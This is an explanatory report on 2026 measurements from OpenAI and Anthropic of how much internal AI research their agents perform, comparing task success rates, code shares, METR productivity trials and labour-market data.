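Until 2026, AI companies published little about how much of their own research AI was doing. That autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic released figures from their internal records. The figures had all risen steeply, but each measured something different.

| What the company counted | Out of | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tasks of two to four hours that agents finished unaided | Tasks of that length that researchers gave to agents | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
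| OpenAI: the same for tasks of four to eight hours | Tasks of that length that researchers gave to agents | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Anthropic: lines of code that Claude wrote | Lines added to the company's codebase | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic: work that Claude led | AI research and development work, weighted by human working time | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

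### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expects people to supervise that system too, so the 2028 target falls short of full automation.

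The definition of the intern includes no minimum success rate and no limit on how much direction the intern may need. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. A system can meet the definition and still need help on tasks much shorter than those in the definition.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked of them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably raises the success rates. It is usually harder to judge whether an agent has suggested a promising line of research than whether it has fixed a broken program, so the tasks that remain are more likely to be the kind that agents do well.

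The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported the share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes, the mix of tasks had changed since March, so some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

A made-up example shows how large that effect could be. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and never improve. If 5% of the tasks researchers delegate are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and 43% of the tasks are easy, the rate is 46%. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time. If the tasks within each time band also got harder, the figures understate how much the agents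 improved.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The second task is programming, which comes first in most forecasts of what AI will automate.

How much time agents save at these success rates depends on how long it takes to check their results. Suppose a researcher gives agents a hundred tasks that would each take her three hours, spends half an hour checking each result, and redoes the failed ones herself. The work would take her 300 hours without agents, 281 hours at a success rate of 23%, 212 at 46%, and 113 at 79%. On these assumptions, the improvement between March and October raised the saving from 6% of her time to 29%. Agents that succeed 25% of the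 time would save her only 8%, and she would lose time on any kind of task where they succeed less than one time in six.

Researchers clearly find agents worth using. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by October $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 a day. In October agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. These figures measure activity, so an agent that spends all night on a bad idea raises them as much as one that finds a good idea.

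OpenAI also asked 101 people how many colleagues they would give up for the agents. The median respondent would trade 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access. The choice was hypothetical, but taken literally, it implies that six people with agents would do as much work as ten without, making each person about 1.7 times as productive.

### Anthropic's two shares

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the share of lines added to the company's main codebase that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. By May 2026 it was over 80%. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because its tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other software, not people. Its leaders have put the figure at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code.

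The typical engineer at Anthropic was adding eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. According to a guess in an earlier post on Redwood Research's blog, engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, since AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

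The second share covers more than code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much AI contributes to the company's AI research and development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated the work on the 0-to-5 scale from Epoch AI's list of research tasks.

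In August, Claude led 26% of the work, meaning it did most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervised (level 4). It did none of the work entirely by itself. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so about two-thirds was at level 3, where people and AI collaborate.

The cut-off at level 4 may make the change look more sudden than it was. A task counts in full once Claude does most of it and not at all before then. Many kinds of work could therefore cross the line within a few months even if Claude's contribution to each had grown gradually. The 26% could rise quickly again because so much work is only one level below the cut-off. It could also stall if people have to stay involved in that work for a reason that better models don't remove, such as having to decide what the result should look like.

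Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things. OpenAI counts only tasks that researchers gave to an agent, while Anthropic also counts the work they didn't delegate. A company could have a high success rate on delegated tasks even if people did nearly all of its research.

### Work that nobody would have done

AI's share of work can also rise without AI taking over anything that people used to do. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's service to a thousandth of its earlier level. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody was going to spend that long on it, so it would not have happened without Claude.

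A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected to measuring the fraction of work that AI does, because AI changes what work a company chooses to do. Suppose a team does 100 hours of research a week, and AI adds work that would have taken people another 35 hours, but that they would not have done without AI. AI now does 35 of 135 hours, or 26%, though the people work as much as before. The extra work has some value, but it tends to be the work that people had judged least worth their time. It is not clear how much of Anthropic's 26% is work of this kind.

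The companies also use their own models as graders. Claude rates how much of the work Claude does, and OpenAI's classifier judges OpenAI's agents. If a model overlooks a type of mistake when it writes code, a grader built on a similar model may overlook it too. It is also unclear whether the companies would prefer the figures to be too high or too low. High figures impress customers and investors, but they also strengthen the case for regulation. On the weekend OpenAI published its September figures, its chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

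In May 2026 METR reviewed the conclusions about AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because its sample was small and its questions were coarse, and because of how it framed them. Anthropic has since said it will give outside evaluators access to its data so they can monitor measures like these.

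### Checking the real speed

Self-reports are a poor guide to how much faster AI makes people. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects that most of them had worked on for years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

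METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses using the new data to better assess how much AI accelerates AI research. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but the margins of error on both included no gain. The trial had also become hard to run because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial likely underestimates the time saved.

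Neither trial measures today's agents, and fixing bugs in mature software is not AI research. The trials are more useful as a check on surveys. In the first one, the programmers believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. In a March 2026 survey of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with the company's newest model as they would with no AI. If they overestimated by the same factor, the true figure was about 2.7. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor, but Anthropic also expected the true figure to be somewhat lower than four, and it cited METR's work.

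Faster staff don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, and estimates of how much they do speed it up differed widely. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to help its staff roughly ten times as much as it already did before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called that very hard to believe and guessed that progress would double once staff worked about five times as fast.

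METR's estimate that AI had helped Anthropic's progress reach about twice its historical rate supports the lower number. According to the website Globaia, METR used internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. If AI had to make people forty times as fast to have that effect, Anthropic's staff would surely have noticed. But the estimate covers only clearly defined tasks, where progress may be faster than it is overall, and METR had no comparison group of researchers working without AI.

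### What people still do

OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list, sorting what researchers ask agents to do into its six phases:

1. Deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
2. Designing research ideas and engineering plans
3. Building code and datasets
4. Running training, tests and hardware
5. Analysing experiments and models
6. Communicating findings and decisions

OpenAI classified the tokens (small pieces of text) that its agents wrote by type of work. In January 2026 most of them went into code for research and infrastructure. By August every type of work had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. That fraction is limited evidence of how much planning AI did, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and the code for the project takes thousands of lines. Planning would be a small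 fraction of the tokens even if AI did all of it.

There are more direct signs that AI has taken over some of the help researchers used to give one another. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee expressed regret at a similar loss of small favours between colleagues.

In the phases of research that come after deciding what to work on, Anthropic's tests suggest that AI does best when someone has fixed the goal. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how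 inefficient the original code is, so the comparison between models and people is more informative than the figure of 52.

Anthropic also gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between a strong model that learned from the weak supervisor and one that learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, and they designed every experiment. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so it may work mainly in the setting where Anthropic scored it.

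Anthropic has tried to measure judgement too. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. The best model's suggestion was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Neither set is a fair sample of the decisions a researcher makes, so the results show that models are improving but not whether they have better judgement than the researchers they work with.

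OpenAI researchers complained in interviews about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviewers asked about, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

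Checking AI's work has become more of a burden as AI produces more of it. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code, and it now has an automated reviewer read every change first. In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, and a day later it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A sign error in a proof is much easier to find than a subtle flaw in an experiment, so AI research could need more checking than mathematics does.

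### Comparison with other work

Outside AI research, the evidence comes from benchmarks and employment data. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, the test built from freelance projects, had reached 41.3% by November 2026. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that global call-centre employment had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove the chatbots caused it.

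These measures have no common scale. OpenAI reports how often agents succeed at tasks that researchers chose to give them, and Anthropic reports AI's share of one company's work. The Remote Labor Index compares finished projects with a professional's, and Revelio Labs counts jobs. The difference between 41.3% and 46% therefore doesn't show which kind of work is further along, and a 5.3% fall in employment could happen whether AI handles a small or a very large share of customers' calls.

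*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared different jobs by how much text OpenAI's own employees had its tools generate. Between November 2025 and June 2026, monthly output grew more than fiftyfold for the median researcher and thirteenfold for the median employee in a legal role. Both groups work for the same company and can use the same tools, so the difference is more informative than one between an AI company and a law firm. But text volume measures use of the tools, not work completed, and coding agents produce a lot of text. Several of the people who conducted the study work for OpenAI, and lawyers at an AI company are unlikely to be typical of their profession.

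The measurements support the research-first view of where AI is deployed. AI companies use AI more heavily in their own research than in their legal work, and the share of research that AI leads at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. The measurements give much less support to the claim that AI research is easier for AI than other computer work, since scores on freelance projects, which include design and video as well as code, rose about as much.

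Job losses, by contrast, fit the economy-first view. Call centres employ fewer people than they did, while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported that AI has replaced its researchers. But a call centre has a limited number of calls to answer, so it needs fewer people when chatbots answer some of them. An AI company that can run more experiments will usually think of more to run.

The order in which tasks within AI research are being automated is clearer than where AI research falls in the order of jobs. Agents are reliable at watching a training run, good at improving a score that somebody else has defined, and weaker at choosing what to study. Some of the same weaknesses appear elsewhere. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees.

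A proper comparison of AI research with another occupation would require measuring both the same way. For example, an insurance company could sample 15,000 tasks from its own records, as Anthropic did, and have people and AI rate them on the same six levels.
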